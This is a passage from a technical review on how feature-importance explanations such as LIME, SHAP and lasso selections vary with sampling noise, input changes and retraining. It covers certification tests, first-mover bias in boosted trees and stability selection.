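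In their tests, the index for ST-SHAP was 1.0 whenever the budget filled whole layers, and its regressions matched the model's outputs about as well as Kernel SHAP's did. However, they limited every explanation to four non-zero features, so they measured the instability of a sparse version of SHAP. Near-ties can change which features make a list of four, just as they can with LIME's list of five.

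Repeatable scores can still be wrong. If ST-SHAP uses only layer 1, feature $j$ gets the average of two effects, adding it to an empty set and removing it from the full set. ST-SHAP then adds the same amount to every feature to make the scores sum correctly. This gives exact Shapley values if features interact at most in pairs. But suppose three of 15 features together add 1 to the prediction, and only when all three are present. The exact score is 0.333 for each of these three and 0 for the rest, but the layer-1 scores are 0.467 and −0.033 in every run. On real data, the layer-1 scores nearly matched the exact ones for a random forest on Boston house prices (an average R² of 0.99) but not for one on credit-card defaults (0.02).

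Changing the background data, which SHAP uses to fill in missing features, can similarly reduce noise but add error. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), replacing randomly sampled background rows with cluster centres reduced the variation between runs, but in many cases it moved the scores further from the reference values. Even high-confidence predictions could have unstable explanations.

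*The best way to select features?* (Man and Chan, 2020) compared LIME and SHAP by ranking the features of random forests 100 times with each method. It measured instability as the square root of the average variance in rank among the top $k$ features. LIME was at least as stable as SHAP when $k$ was small, but SHAP was more stable on the simulated data when $k$ covered most of the features. On simulated data with 40 features, LIME ranked the same feature first in all 100 runs, while SHAP ranked a different one first in about 80. On the tumour data, SHAP ranked one feature first in every run, and LIME ranked the same feature first in more than 90.

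These results depend on Man and Chan's choice of SHAP software. They used an explainer that samples random orderings of the features, and they note that SHAP's version for tree models would have scored zero instability because it makes no random draws. They preferred the sampling version because it also applies to other models, and because a forest changes during cross-validation anyway. Their comparison therefore shows that SHAP, a dense method, can be as noisy as LIME, though it need not be.

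Man and Chan also found that the instability kept falling as they averaged more repeats, up to 1,000, but stayed above zero on three of their four datasets. They concluded that the selected features don't converge to a unique set. A simpler explanation is that some features have nearly equal scores. Averaging 1,000 repeats reduces the noise by a factor of about 32, so features whose scores differ by less than the remaining noise continue to change rank.

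Kernel SHAP and LIME can both be quite repeatable when neither has to drop features. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) explained a random forest's income predictions for 120 people, with all 12 features in every explanation. Between two runs on the same person, the typical rank correlation was 0.997 for Kernel SHAP and 0.944 for LIME, and the top three features were typically the same. The share of credit LIME gave to age varied about five times as much as the share SHAP gave it. But Kernel SHAP queried the forest about 60,000 times per explanation and LIME only 5,000, which may partly explain the difference.

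### Small changes in the input

Researchers have also asked whether similar inputs get similar explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured this by searching near an input $x$ for the point $x'$ that changes the explanation $e$ most for its distance:

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\frac{\|e(x)-e(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

In their two-feature illustration, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points. On images of handwritten digits, small changes to the input affected the explanations from every method they tested. LIME was the most sensitive, which they attributed to its sparse explanations built from blocks of pixels.

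Sampling noise can look like sensitivity to the input in this measure. If rerunning LIME on the same input moves its scores by 0.01, two inputs 0.001 apart give a ratio of about 10 even if the explanation doesn't depend on the input. Part of the variation may also come from the model. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether an explanation should be steady when the model isn't, and answer that someone debugging the model would want to see its erratic behaviour, while someone studying the underlying phenomenon would not.

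Later tests gave conflicting results about which method is more stable. In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021), SHAP was the most robust by the same kind of ratio when explaining logistic regression and naive Bayes, and LIME appeared to be the least robust overall. But a third method did better than SHAP on two measures that use only the top five features.

Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond single-model XAI*, found the reverse order with neural networks on five datasets. They changed each input slightly, kept the copies whose predicted class stayed the same, and averaged the rank correlation between the original explanation and those of the copies. SHAP scored 0.09 to 0.36 and LIME 0.18 to 0.56, with SHAP lower on every dataset. Correlation between features is unlikely to be the cause, because they had removed highly correlated features first.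 Their measure ranks every feature, so it also counts swaps among features that barely matter. But DeepLIFT, which traces the output back through the network's layers, scored 0.79 to 0.98 by the same measure.

To account for noise, Patel first measured how much each method's scores move when nothing changes. He then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band, using three, five or ten bands and two ways of drawing them. Kernel SHAP's score for age moved 2.4 to 59 times as much as its own noise across the six cases, while LIME's moved more than its noise in only two.

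SHAP scores must add up to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction, so when the prediction changes, at least one score must change too. In LIME, the linear model's constant term can absorb the change. SHAP's larger response therefore doesn't necessarily make it less reliable. The importance rankings hardly changed with either method, and the top three features typically stayed the same. In the worked example with two near-copies, ridge regression's scores barely changed, but the ranking reversed. Rankings are stable when the gaps between scores are large compared with the changes, and the gaps between near-copies are often too small.

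### Certifying a top-k list

More queries reduce sampling noise in both LIME and SHAP, whether or not the explanation is sparse. Near-ties become a problem only when someone has to choose between the tied features. If two nearly identical features have almost equal scores, the dense scores from any run show that both matter about equally, but the top feature may change from run to run.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, developed tests for whether a ranking would survive with unlimited samples. They treat each estimated score as a normally distributed variable centred on its true value. The test for the top feature takes into account that the highest estimate may have won partly by luck. When the runner-up is the closest rival, the test reduces to

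$$\frac{\hat\phi_1-\hat\phi_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}>Z_{\alpha/2}$$

where $\hat\phi_1$ and $\hat\phi_2$ are the two scores and $s_1$ and $s_2$ their standard errors. If the top feature passes, the procedure tests the next one against everything below it, and so on until a test fails. The features that passed form a ranking that is correct with probability of at least 1 − α.

For example, suppose four features have scores of 0.30, 0.20, 0.18 and 0.05, each with a standard error of 0.01, and let α = 0.05. The gap between the first and second scores is 7.1 times its standard error, above the required 1.96. The gap between the second and third is only 1.4 times its standard error, so the procedure certifies the first place and stops.

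A separate procedure certifies a set of top features, but not their order, by comparing every feature on the list with every feature left off. In the example, it can certify the top three but not the top two, because 0.20 and 0.18 are too close. A reader who doesn't need exactly two features can avoid the near-tie by ending the list where the gap between scores is larger. Certifying the top two would take about twice as many samples, or nearly 200 times as many if the scores were 0.200 and 0.198.

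An analyst can't keep sampling until the test passes, because each new attempt is another chance to pass by luck. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two solutions. SPRT-SHAP uses a stricter test that remains valid however often the analyst checks. StableSHAP discards the estimates of any two features it can't separate and draws new samples for them, and the number of samples again depends on one over the squared gap. Features with a clear rank need few samples. In one explanation of an income prediction, marital status ranked first by such a wide margin that the initial 100 samples were enough.

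They checked the tests on neural networks trained on five datasets, with 30 inputs from each and 50 runs per input. The error rate never exceeded α, even for Kernel SHAP, whose scores are not quite independent, although the theory assumes they are. But on a German credit dataset with α = 0.05, the procedure couldn't certify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs. Certifying an order was harder than certifying a set. With α = 0.1, SPRT-SHAP certified the top-five set on all five datasets but didn't certify the order of those features on any of them.

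Goldwasser and Hooker adapted S-LIME for LIME with the lasso, using a threshold of α/K at each of the K steps to account for repeated testing. This version certified the top two features on all five datasets but the top five on only three.

A certificate applies to one trained model, one input and one way of drawing samples. In the worked example, a tiny change in the data reversed the order of the two ridge coefficients. With enough queries, an analyst could certify predictor 1 as the top feature for the model fitted before the change and predictor 2 for the model fitted after it.

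## Retrained models and changing SHAP rankings

TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for tree models, makes no random draws, so any change in a ranking after retraining comes from the new model or from new data used to train or explain it. Most of the evidence on retraining therefore comes from boosted trees, usually trained with the XGBoost library.

### Why no ranking can agree with every good model

Caraker and colleagues define three properties a reader might want from a feature ranking. A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it puts feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever the model gives $j$ the larger score. It is *stable* if it is the same for every model, and *complete* if it orders every pair without ties. They prove that no ranking can have all three if two of the models rank some pair of features in opposite orders.

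Suppose model $f$ gives feature $j$ a larger score than feature $k$, and model $f'$ gives $k$ the larger score. A complete ranking has to place one above the other, say $j$ above $k$. If the ranking is stable, it also places $j$ above $k$ for $f'$. But a ranking that is faithful to $f'$ has to place $k$ above $j$, which is a contradiction. If the ranking instead places $k$ above $j$, the same argument contradicts faithfulness to $f$.

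Caraker and colleagues call the proof deliberately simple, and they checked it with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The proof uses only the order of the scores and does not involve SHAP or correlation. The scores can therefore be lasso coefficients, most of them zero, or SHAP values, none of them zero. The uniform-stability theorem distinguishes the lasso from ridge regression, but this theorem does not. A change from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) meets its condition just as well as a change from (0.50, 0) to (0, 0.50).

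Caraker and colleagues show that good models must disagree about the order of two features if the features play symmetric roles, meaning that exchanging them leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. If a model scores the two features differently, exchanging those two inputs gives a new model with the scores reversed. The new model predicts equally well on average, so both models belong to the same Rashomon set.

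Exact symmetry between features is rare, but when features are highly correlated, approximate symmetry is enough for their ranking to change on retraining. Suppose two standardised predictors have correlation ρ, the best linear model gives them coefficients of 0.6 and 0.4, and the noise has variance 1. Moving the coefficients to (0.5, 0.5), where the predictors tie, raises the mean squared error by $0.02(1-\rho)$. The error rises from 1 to 1.02 if the predictors are uncorrelated, but only to 1.0002 at ρ = 0.99. An analyst needs about 200 examples in the first case and 20,000 in the second for the difference between the coefficients to be twice its standard error.

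Caraker and colleagues describe the ranking of two symmetric features as a coin flip, which is true if both the data and the random seed change. In one fixed dataset, though, one feature will happen to be slightly more closely related to the outcome, and most seeds may favour it. Caraker and colleagues got identical XGBoost rankings from 50 different seeds when they let every tree use all the rows and columns, which is XGBoost's default. An analyst who changes only the seed could therefore find perfect stability and still get a different ranking from a new sample.

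### First-mover bias

Boosted trees might be especially prone to ranking reversals because each tree learns from the errors of the trees before it. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that the feature chosen first from a correlated group absorbs much of the group's shared signal. Later trees fit what is left, which still favours the feature already in use. Its score grows and the others get less credit, although a different seed could have started with another feature from the group.

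Their smallest example uses linear steps instead of trees. The outcome is feature A plus noise, and feature B has a correlation of ρ = 0.9 with A. The first step uses A and removes part of A's signal. In the next step, A would still reduce the error 1.23 times as much as B (1/ρ²), so the algorithm picks A again.

In this example A is the better feature, so it leaves out the case that matters most, where the two are equally good. Suppose the outcome is the average of A and B, so that both have a covariance of 0.95 with it. One step on A with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers A's covariance with the residual to 0.855 and B's only to 0.8645, so the next step picks B. The steps keep alternating between the two features, and neither gets ahead. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this, and attribute the bias in real boosted trees to threshold splits, deeper trees and the random choice of columns for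 each tree. Their case for the mechanism therefore rests more on experiments than on the derivation.

The most direct experiment used a group of five equally relevant features with a correlation of 0.9. As a single model gained trees, the largest score's share of the group's total rose steadily. The share stayed flat when the same number of trees was split among independently trained models and the scores were averaged.

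A single model with about 15,000 trees had the least reproducible rankings at every level of feature correlation. The average rank correlation between its runs was 0.955 with uncorrelated features and 0.927 at ρ = 0.95. An ordinary tuned model reached 0.972 with uncorrelated features, so part of the large model's instability does not come from feature correlation.

### The predicted imbalance and the measured one

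Caraker and colleagues also predict how unequal the scores in a group should be. Once the first feature is in use, the part of its partner that it can't predict has variance $1-\rho^2$. They assume that the trees split on the two features in the ratio 1 to $1-\rho^2$ and that SHAP scores are proportional to the number of splits. The first feature's score should then be

$$\frac{\varphi_{\text{first}}}{\varphi_{\text{other}}}=\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

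times that of any other feature in the group. At ρ = 0.9, about 84 of 100 splits would go to the first of two features and 16 to the second, a ratio of 5.26. The table compares the prediction with the split counts that they measured in XGBoost models of 100 trees.

| Tree depth | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted, any depth | 1.10 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
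| 3 | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| 6 | 1.65 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| 10 | 2.23 | 2.28 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

The prediction is far too high for strongly correlated features and, at ρ = 0.3, too low at every depth. Part of the reason is that a tree with a single split captures only 2/π, or about 64%, of the variance of a normally distributed feature, so much of the shared signal remains for other features. A corrected formula, $1/(1-0.6\rho^2)$, gives 1.95 at ρ = 0.9, close to the measured 1.99 for depth 1. The correction doesn't help with deep trees, whose ratio is above 2 even when the features are weakly correlated. The simulation also used a learning rate of 1, whereas the derivation assumes a small one. Caraker and colleagues treat the original formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction, but at ρ = 0.95 it seems too inaccurate even for that.

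Caraker and colleagues make a stronger claim about the lasso, that it selects exactly one feature from each correlated group. This would make the ratio infinite at any positive correlation, but the two-predictor calculation contradicts it. With λ = 0.3, a correlation of 0.5 between the predictors, and correlations of 0.80 and 0.70 with the outcome, the lasso gives coefficients of 0.40 and 0.20, a ratio of 2. If both predictors are equally correlated with the outcome, the ratio is 1 for any ρ below 1. The Lean check doesn't verify the claim, because it takes the claim as a premise, and Caraker and colleagues did not test the lasso empirically. The impossibility theorem doesn't depend on the claim and still covers the lasso.

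### Random forests

A random forest trains each tree independently on its own bootstrap sample, so no tree is fitted to another's residuals and early choices cannot compound. Caraker and colleagues predict that the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. For example, if 500 trees each pick one of two equivalent features at random for their main split, the counts will typically be around 261 and 239. The scores would then differ by about 9%, and by less with more trees.

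As with ridge regression, the ranking can change even when the scores are steady. Whichever feature happens to get 261 splits ranks first, and the next forest may reverse the order.

In the first-mover paper, Caraker and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on the Wisconsin breast-cancer data, where 21 pairs of features have a correlation above 0.9. They kept the data split fixed and retrained 50 times. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.376 for a boosted model and 0.922 for a random forest. Each boosted run searched 30 random hyperparameter settings and kept the best model, so the low figure reflects changes in tree depth and learning rate as well as the seed. Searching 200 settings lowered the correlation slightly, to 0.339.

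The forest's advantage was smaller elsewhere. On California house prices, the rank correlation was 0.998 for the forest and 0.969 for the boosted model, but the forest predicted worse. In a simulation with 50 features in groups of five and ρ = 0.9, the forest's rank correlation was again high (0.978), but its top-five lists overlapped by only 0.375 between runs, compared with about 0.55 for a tuned boosted model. Reordering features within a group can't explain the low overlap, because the strongest group has exactly five members. Caraker and colleagues attribute it to the forest's much larger prediction error.

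### How often rankings flip in simulations

Caraker and colleagues simulated 2,000 cases with 20 features in four groups of five and trained XGBoost with 50 seeds. At ρ = 0.9, two models put features from the same group in opposite orders 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected when the order is arbitrary. For features from different groups, the rate was below 2%.

The 48% doesn't apply to every simulation with ρ = 0.9. Another simulation in the same paper, with 10 features and 1,000 cases, gave a within-group flip rate of 18.7% at ρ = 0.9 and 16.0% at ρ = 0.5. The flip rate evidently depends on the simulation's design as well as on the correlation, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two results.

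Overall rank correlation can hide flips almost completely. With 50 features in ten groups of five, a ranking that ordered the groups perfectly but shuffled the features within each group at random would still have an average rank correlation of 0.99 between runs. In the first-mover paper's simulation, the rank correlation between runs of a tuned boosted model fell only from 0.972 with uncorrelated features to 0.952 at ρ = 0.95, but this small drop doesn't show that the order within groups was stable.

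In the same simulation, Caraker and colleagues combined seven data samples with seven model seeds at ρ = 0.9 to separate the effect of the data from that of the model. For a tuned boosted model, the model seed accounted for 41% of the variation in importance scores and the data sample for 38%, with the rest due to interaction and noise. Varying only the seed or only the data would have missed a large part of the instability.

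### High correlation is not enough

The breast-cancer data show how much flip rates vary between pairs of highly correlated features. In these data, "worst" means the average of the three largest values in an image. The table also includes a simulated credit dataset in which one hidden factor, creditworthiness, drives most of the features. All the models are XGBoost models from Caraker and colleagues, 50 for the cancer data and 25 for the credit data.

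| Data | Pair of features | Correlation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Worst perimeter, worst area | 0.98 | 48% |
| Breast cancer | Mean concavity, mean concave points | 0.96 | 42% |
| Breast cancer | Worst radius, worst perimeter | 0.99 | 36% |
| Breast cancer | Mean radius, mean perimeter | 0.99 | 28% |
| Breast cancer | Mean area, mean concave points | 0.82 | 2% |
| Simulated credit | Credit score, years employed | 0.92 | 12% |
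| Simulated credit | Income, debt-to-income ratio | 0.99 | 8% |
| Simulated credit | Income, credit score | 0.98 | 0% |

Two correlated features swap ranks often only when they are also about equally important. In Caraker and colleagues' lending example, income and the debt-to-income ratio trade places about half the time, but in their own simulation the two flipped only 8% of the time. On 32,581 real loans from Lending Club, no correlated pair was unstable, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important. For instance, a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age had about three times the score.

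The share of models that rank the less important feature first is approximately $\Phi(-\Delta/\sigma)$, where Δ is the gap between the two features' average scores, σ is the standard deviation of the difference between their scores across models, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Caraker and colleagues tested this approximation on 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets and found it accurate when Δ was at least half of σ. For pairs below that threshold, the predicted share was 40% but the measured share was 18%, perhaps because many of the features in these pairs are barely used and often tie at zero.

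Worst perimeter and worst area have average scores of 0.940 and 0.901, and their gap is about 0.15 times σ, so σ is about 0.26. If retraining moves the two scores independently, each has a standard deviation of about 0.18, or a fifth of its average. If one always rises when the other falls, each has a standard deviation of about 0.13. The SHAP magnitudes therefore also change noticeably here, and the usual defence that only the order of near-equal scores is unstable only partly holds for boosted trees.

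Caraker and colleagues simulated two correlated features, with coefficients that add up to 2, to see how large a difference in importance prevents flips. The table gives the flip rates.

| ρ | Coefficients 1.0 and 1.0 | 1.1 and 0.9 | 1.25 and 0.75 | 1.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 53% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 48% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 48% |

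With equal coefficients, the order is arbitrary even at moderate correlation. Stronger correlation widens the range of unequal coefficients for which it is also arbitrary. The exact boundary is uncertain, because in a repeat of the experiment at ρ = 0.9 with 20 models per setting, the coefficients 1.1 and 0.9 produced no flips, compared with 48% in the table.

They base their claim that conditional SHAP doesn't prevent reversals partly on a similar experiment. But they tested the software's "interventional" setting, which is marginal SHAP by the usual definition, so the experiment provides little evidence about conditional SHAP. This doesn't affect their theoretical argument, which rests on symmetry.

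### Seeds, splits and other importance scores

Of the 435 pairs of features in the breast-cancer data, 162 (37%) had a flip rate above 10% across 50 XGBoost models. The split into training and test data also changed with each seed. When Caraker and colleagues fixed both sets and changed only the seed, 102 pairs (23%) were unstable. They conclude that randomness in training accounts for about 63% of the instability and the changing test set for the rest. But the training examples changed with the split too, so the other 60 pairs may reflect new training data as much as new test data.

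Both percentages include every pair of features, even pairs that hardly affect the predictions. They give a swap between the 27th and 28th features the same weight as a swap between the first and second, so a reader who cares about the top three learns little from them.

Other boosting libraries gave similar counts, with 183 unstable pairs for LightGBM and 160 for CatBoost. Permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling one feature's values lowers a model's accuracy, was much less stable. It had 396 unstable pairs (91%), compared with 180 (41%) for TreeSHAP in the same experiment. Both methods give nearly every feature a score, so density alone doesn't determine stability here either.

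Caraker and colleagues note that 175 of the 180 pairs that were unstable under SHAP were also unstable under permutation importance, and conclude that the correlated features, not the scoring method, cause the instability. The overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because if 91% of all pairs are unstable under permutation importance, we would expect about 164 of any 180 pairs to be unstable. The correlation of 0.46 between the two methods' flip rates supports their conclusion better.

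Small neural networks were less stable than boosted trees, with 380 feature pairs (87%) unstable across 20 networks. TreeSHAP doesn't work for neural networks, so these scores came from Kernel SHAP, which adds its own noise. To measure that noise, Caraker and colleagues kept one network fixed and computed its scores 20 times with different background samples. With 50 background rows, 47 pairs (11%) were unstable, and with 200 rows, 18 (4%) were. The order of worst perimeter and worst area flipped in 40% of comparisons between networks but never when the network stayed the same. Most of the instability therefore came from training, and more queries would not have removed it.

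Less informative data also makes flips more common. In a simulation at ρ = 0.8, 7 of 20 within-group pairs were unstable when the two classes were equally common, and all 20 were when one class was five times as common as the other. In another simulation, at ρ = 0.9, deleting 10% of the values at random raised the number of unstable pairs from 12 to 20.

### Individual explanations

The rankings so far average absolute SHAP scores over many cases, but a rejected loan applicant sees only their own scores. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 applications with five correlated kinds of income (salary, bonus, overtime, commission and equity) and three unrelated features, then trained 25 XGBoost models. Of the 6,602 denied applicants, 43.2% got a different main reason for denial depending on the model. Salary and bonus changed places more often than any other pair.

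An applicant who is told that their bonus was too low still learns that their income was the problem, even if the explanation from another model would have named their salary. The simulation results are not similarly reassuring when the correlated features call for different responses, such as earning more and paying off debt.

### A survey of 77 datasets

To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets, mostly from a standard machine-learning benchmark. In 71 of the datasets (92%), at least one pair of features had an absolute correlation above 0.5. They called a dataset unstable if any such pair had a flip rate above 10%, which was true of 52 of the 77 (68%).

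In the survey, "flip rate" means the share of models that rank two features in the less common order, not the share of pairs of models that disagree. A flip rate above 10% means that at least 3 of the 20 models ranked the two features differently from the rest. If exactly 3 did, 27% of pairs of models would disagree.

One unstable pair of features is enough for a dataset to count as unstable, even if neither feature matters much. Datasets with more features have many more pairs, so they are more likely to meet this definition. The survey found instability in 35% of datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% of those with 20 or more. In their introduction, Caraker and colleagues describe the result as the most important feature changing in 68% of datasets, but the survey didn't measure how often the top feature changed.

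They also call 68% a conservative lower bound, because a pair whose true minority share is 10% crosses the threshold only 32% of the time with 20 models. But the figure could also be too high, because a pair with a true share of 5% crosses the threshold by chance 7.5% of the time. If a dataset has 20 such pairs and they are independent, the chance that at least one crosses it is about 79%. The survey is good evidence that unstable pairs are common in benchmark data, but it doesn't show that most published SHAP rankings are wrong about their leading features.

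The figure also depends on tree depth, number of trees and learning rate. Among eight of the datasets, between 50% and 75% were unstable under each of three combinations of these settings, and four were unstable under all three.

### Other studies of retraining

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads wrote both papers and propose a remedy, averaging SHAP scores over many models, so independent evidence is useful. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025), a large study of methods for interpreting whole models on tabular data, finds that interpretations are often unstable under small random changes to the data or the algorithm. They are notably less stable than the predictions, and more accurate models don't have more stable interpretations. Good performance on test data therefore doesn't indicate that an explanation will stay the same after retraining.

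Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained six kinds of model to predict whether a medical shipment went by air or by surface. They trained each kind on 20 different splits of 5,964 shipment records and ranked the 47 features by Kernel SHAP each time. The table gives the average agreement between the rankings over all 190 pairs of runs.

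| Model | Rank correlation, all features | Jaccard index, top five |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.917 | not given |
| Gradient boosting and random forest | 0.76 to 0.79 | 0.80 and 0.76 |
| Baseline neural network | not given | 0.38 |

The linear model has the most stable full ranking, but the tree ensembles have the most stable top five. Balfaqih and Arief attribute the trees' lower rank correlation to the many features with scores near zero, whose order is mostly noise. An index of 0.80 for five features would result if 40% of pairs of runs had the same top five and the rest differed by one feature. The neural network's index of 0.38 means that two runs typically shared two or three of their top five features.

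The random forest's top SHAP rankings were no more stable than gradient boosting's, unlike on the breast-cancer data. This suggests that the forest's large advantage on the cancer data won't carry over to every dataset. It doesn't refute first-mover bias, because 43 of the 47 features are indicators for a country or a product group, not near-copies of one another, and the study didn't separate correlated features from the rest.

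SHAP rankings also change in cases where correlation is probably not the main cause. In *RoSHAP*, Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a cancer classifier on each of three training splits of a well-known gene dataset. All three models classified the test cases perfectly, but their top three genes by SHAP score differed. As with the breast-cancer gene lists, different sets of genes can predict equally well.

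In a simulation by Xiang and colleagues with 600 cases and 1,000 features, ten features were relevant and only weakly correlated (at most 0.13, by a rough calculation). A single XGBoost model's SHAP scores put four of the ten in the top 12 and gave the strongest one a score of zero. That run was probably unusual, since the same feature never scored zero in 1,000 bootstrap refits. But two of the weaker features scored zero in more than a quarter of the refits, so a relevant feature can score zero even when SHAP is computed exactly, if the trees never split on it.

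## Methods that average, group or report several answers

Refitting a model many times shows whether an explanation is unstable, and the same refits can help fix the problem. An analyst can keep only the results that most fits share, group features that can substitute for one another, or report several answers instead of one.

### Stability selection

Stability selection is a wrapper around any method that selects features, most often the lasso. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proposed it in these steps:

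1. Draw a random half of the examples.
2. Run the lasso on that half, for one value of λ or a range of values, and record the features it selects.
3. Repeat this about 100 times.
4. Keep every feature whose share of selections reaches a threshold τ, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

The method comes with a bound on mistakes. If the lasso selects $q$ of $p$ features on an average half, and $V$ is the number of irrelevant features that survive the threshold, then

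$$\mathbb{E}[V]\;\le\;\frac{1}{2\tau-1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p}$$

With 1,000 features and $q=20$, the expected number of irrelevant features selected is at most 0.5 when τ = 0.9 and at most 2 when τ = 0.6.

The bound is easiest to prove for the variant that Shah and Samworth introduced in *Variable selection with error control* (2011), which splits the examples into two halves each time and runs the lasso on both. Suppose the lasso selects an irrelevant feature from one half with probability $\pi$. The halves share no examples, so the lasso selects the feature from both with probability $\pi^2$. If the feature is selected in at least a share $\tau$ of all the runs, it must be selected from both halves in at least a share $2\tau-1$ of the splits. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most $\pi^2/(2\tau-1)$. If no irrelevant feature is more likely to be selected than the average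 feature, $\pi$ is at most $q/p$, and summing over at most $p$ irrelevant features gives the bound. The bound holds even for a single split. The argument needs two separate halves, and *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) notes that larger subsamples would require a different bound.

Correlation makes the step from $\pi$ to $q/p$ harder to justify. Meinshausen and Bühlmann assume that the irrelevant features are exchangeable, so that the lasso is equally likely to select any of them, and that the lasso does no worse than random guessing. But the lasso selects an irrelevant near-copy of a relevant feature far more often than it selects pure noise. Meinshausen and Bühlmann acknowledge that exchangeability is not guaranteed in real data, although the bound held in their numerical examples. Shah and Samworth drop both assumptions, but they bound only the number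 of surviving features that the lasso rarely selects from half the data, whether or not those features are relevant. Their bound does not count an irrelevant feature that the lasso selects nearly every time.

The earlier example of two uncorrelated relevant predictors and a third with a correlation of 0.7 to both is such a case, because the lasso includes the irrelevant predictor however much data there is. Subsampling can't remove a mistake that every subsample repeats. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's randomised lasso addresses this by multiplying each feature's penalty in each run by a random factor, either 1 or $1/\alpha$. With α = 0.2 and equal probabilities, each penalty is λ or 5λ. Given unlimited data and a small enough λ, the lasso always keeps the two relevant predictors, and it leaves out the third when 0.7 times the sum of their penalties is below the third's own penalty. This happens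 in 3 of 8 runs, when the third has the penalty 5λ and at least one of the others has λ. The irrelevant predictor therefore appears in 62.5% of the runs, and a threshold of 0.9 removes it.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that this works in general without the irrepresentable condition, but their proof requires another condition that rules out nearly identical features. By a rough calculation, data with even one pair of features correlated at ρ = 0.99 would need several million examples to meet it. *2D Stability Selection* (2026) also aims to exclude irrelevant features that correlate with relevant ones, but it adds random noise at several levels to the features instead of perturbing the penalties. Its error bound follows Shah and Samworth's and requires the analyst either to fix λ in advance or to compute it separately from each half of the data.

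Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested both versions of stability selection on 115 bacterial samples with 4,088 genes. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across samples, so only those six could have a real link to the outcome, the rate at which the bacteria produce vitamin B2. A lasso tuned by cross-validation selected 14 shuffled genes. The first four genes that stability selection picked were all unshuffled, and with the randomised lasso, all six unshuffled genes came before any shuffled one.

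This experiment counts errors in one dataset and doesn't measure how much the final list would change with new data. The bound doesn't limit that change either, because a feature with a share near the threshold can enter or leave the list. *On the Selection Stability of Stability Selection and Its Applications* (2024) measures the stability of the whole selected set and uses it to choose the penalty that gives high stability for the least loss of accuracy.

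### Vote splitting

Near-copies create a second problem, which Shah and Samworth call splitting the vote. If the lasso alternates between several copies of a relevant feature, each copy gets only some of the votes. In the two-predictor calculation, the lasso kept both of two equally good predictors in 45% of samples of 100 at ρ = 0.99 and in 15% at ρ = 0.999. Otherwise it kept one of the two, each with equal probability. An analyst who draws half-samples of 100 observations would therefore find each predictor in about 72% of runs in the first case and 58% in the second. A threshold of 0.9 rejects both predictors in both cases, although nearly every run contains at least one of them.

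Faletto and Bien extended their theorem about the lasso's arbitrary choice between two proxies (noisy copies of a hidden variable) to stability selection. As the sample grows, each proxy's expected share of the votes falls to a half or less, while the share of a weaker, directly observed feature approaches 1. Stability selection therefore ranks the weaker feature first, even though either proxy would predict better on its own. Even with no noise in the outcome and the most favourable constants, the lasso theorem requires about 44,000 examples, and the stability selection result requires twice as many.

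But the effect appears in much smaller samples. Faletto and Bien simulated 200 examples with 100 features. Ten of the features were proxies with a correlation of 0.9 with a hidden variable, ten had weaker effects of their own, and eighty were noise. The hidden variable had the largest effect, but many of the weaker features got more votes than any of its proxies.

Across 1,000 simulated datasets, stability selection produced the most stable feature sets at most model sizes, by the chance-corrected measure of Nogueira and colleagues. It did so largely by leaving out every proxy for the most important variable, which made its predictions worse. A method can therefore score high on stability by consistently omitting the features that matter most.

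### Pooling the votes of a cluster

Faletto and Bien's remedy, cluster stability selection, counts votes for clusters of features, which the analyst defines beforehand from prior knowledge or with a clustering algorithm. The lasso still runs on the individual features, but a cluster gets a vote whenever the lasso selects at least one of its members. If a cluster contains ten proxies and the lasso picks one per run, all ten equally often, each proxy gets 10% of the votes and the cluster gets 100%.

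The method then replaces each selected cluster with a single new feature, which can be the plain average of its members, an average weighted by each member's share of the votes, or the one member with the most votes. Shah and Samworth's bound still holds, with clusters in place of features. For example, if τ = 0.9, then among clusters with at most a 10% chance of a vote from one half of the data, the expected number that the method selects is at most an eighth of the number that the lasso selects from a single half.

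In the simulation, keeping one member per cluster gave better predictions than the lasso and plain stability selection, and more stable sets than the lasso. Averaging the members improved both prediction and stability further, partly because the average of ten noisy copies is a better measurement than any one of them. But a model that uses the average needs all ten features, so it isn't sparse for the hospital that wants to order fewer tests. Faletto and Bien count the average as one feature when they compare model sizes, and acknowledge that this gives averaging an unfair advantage.

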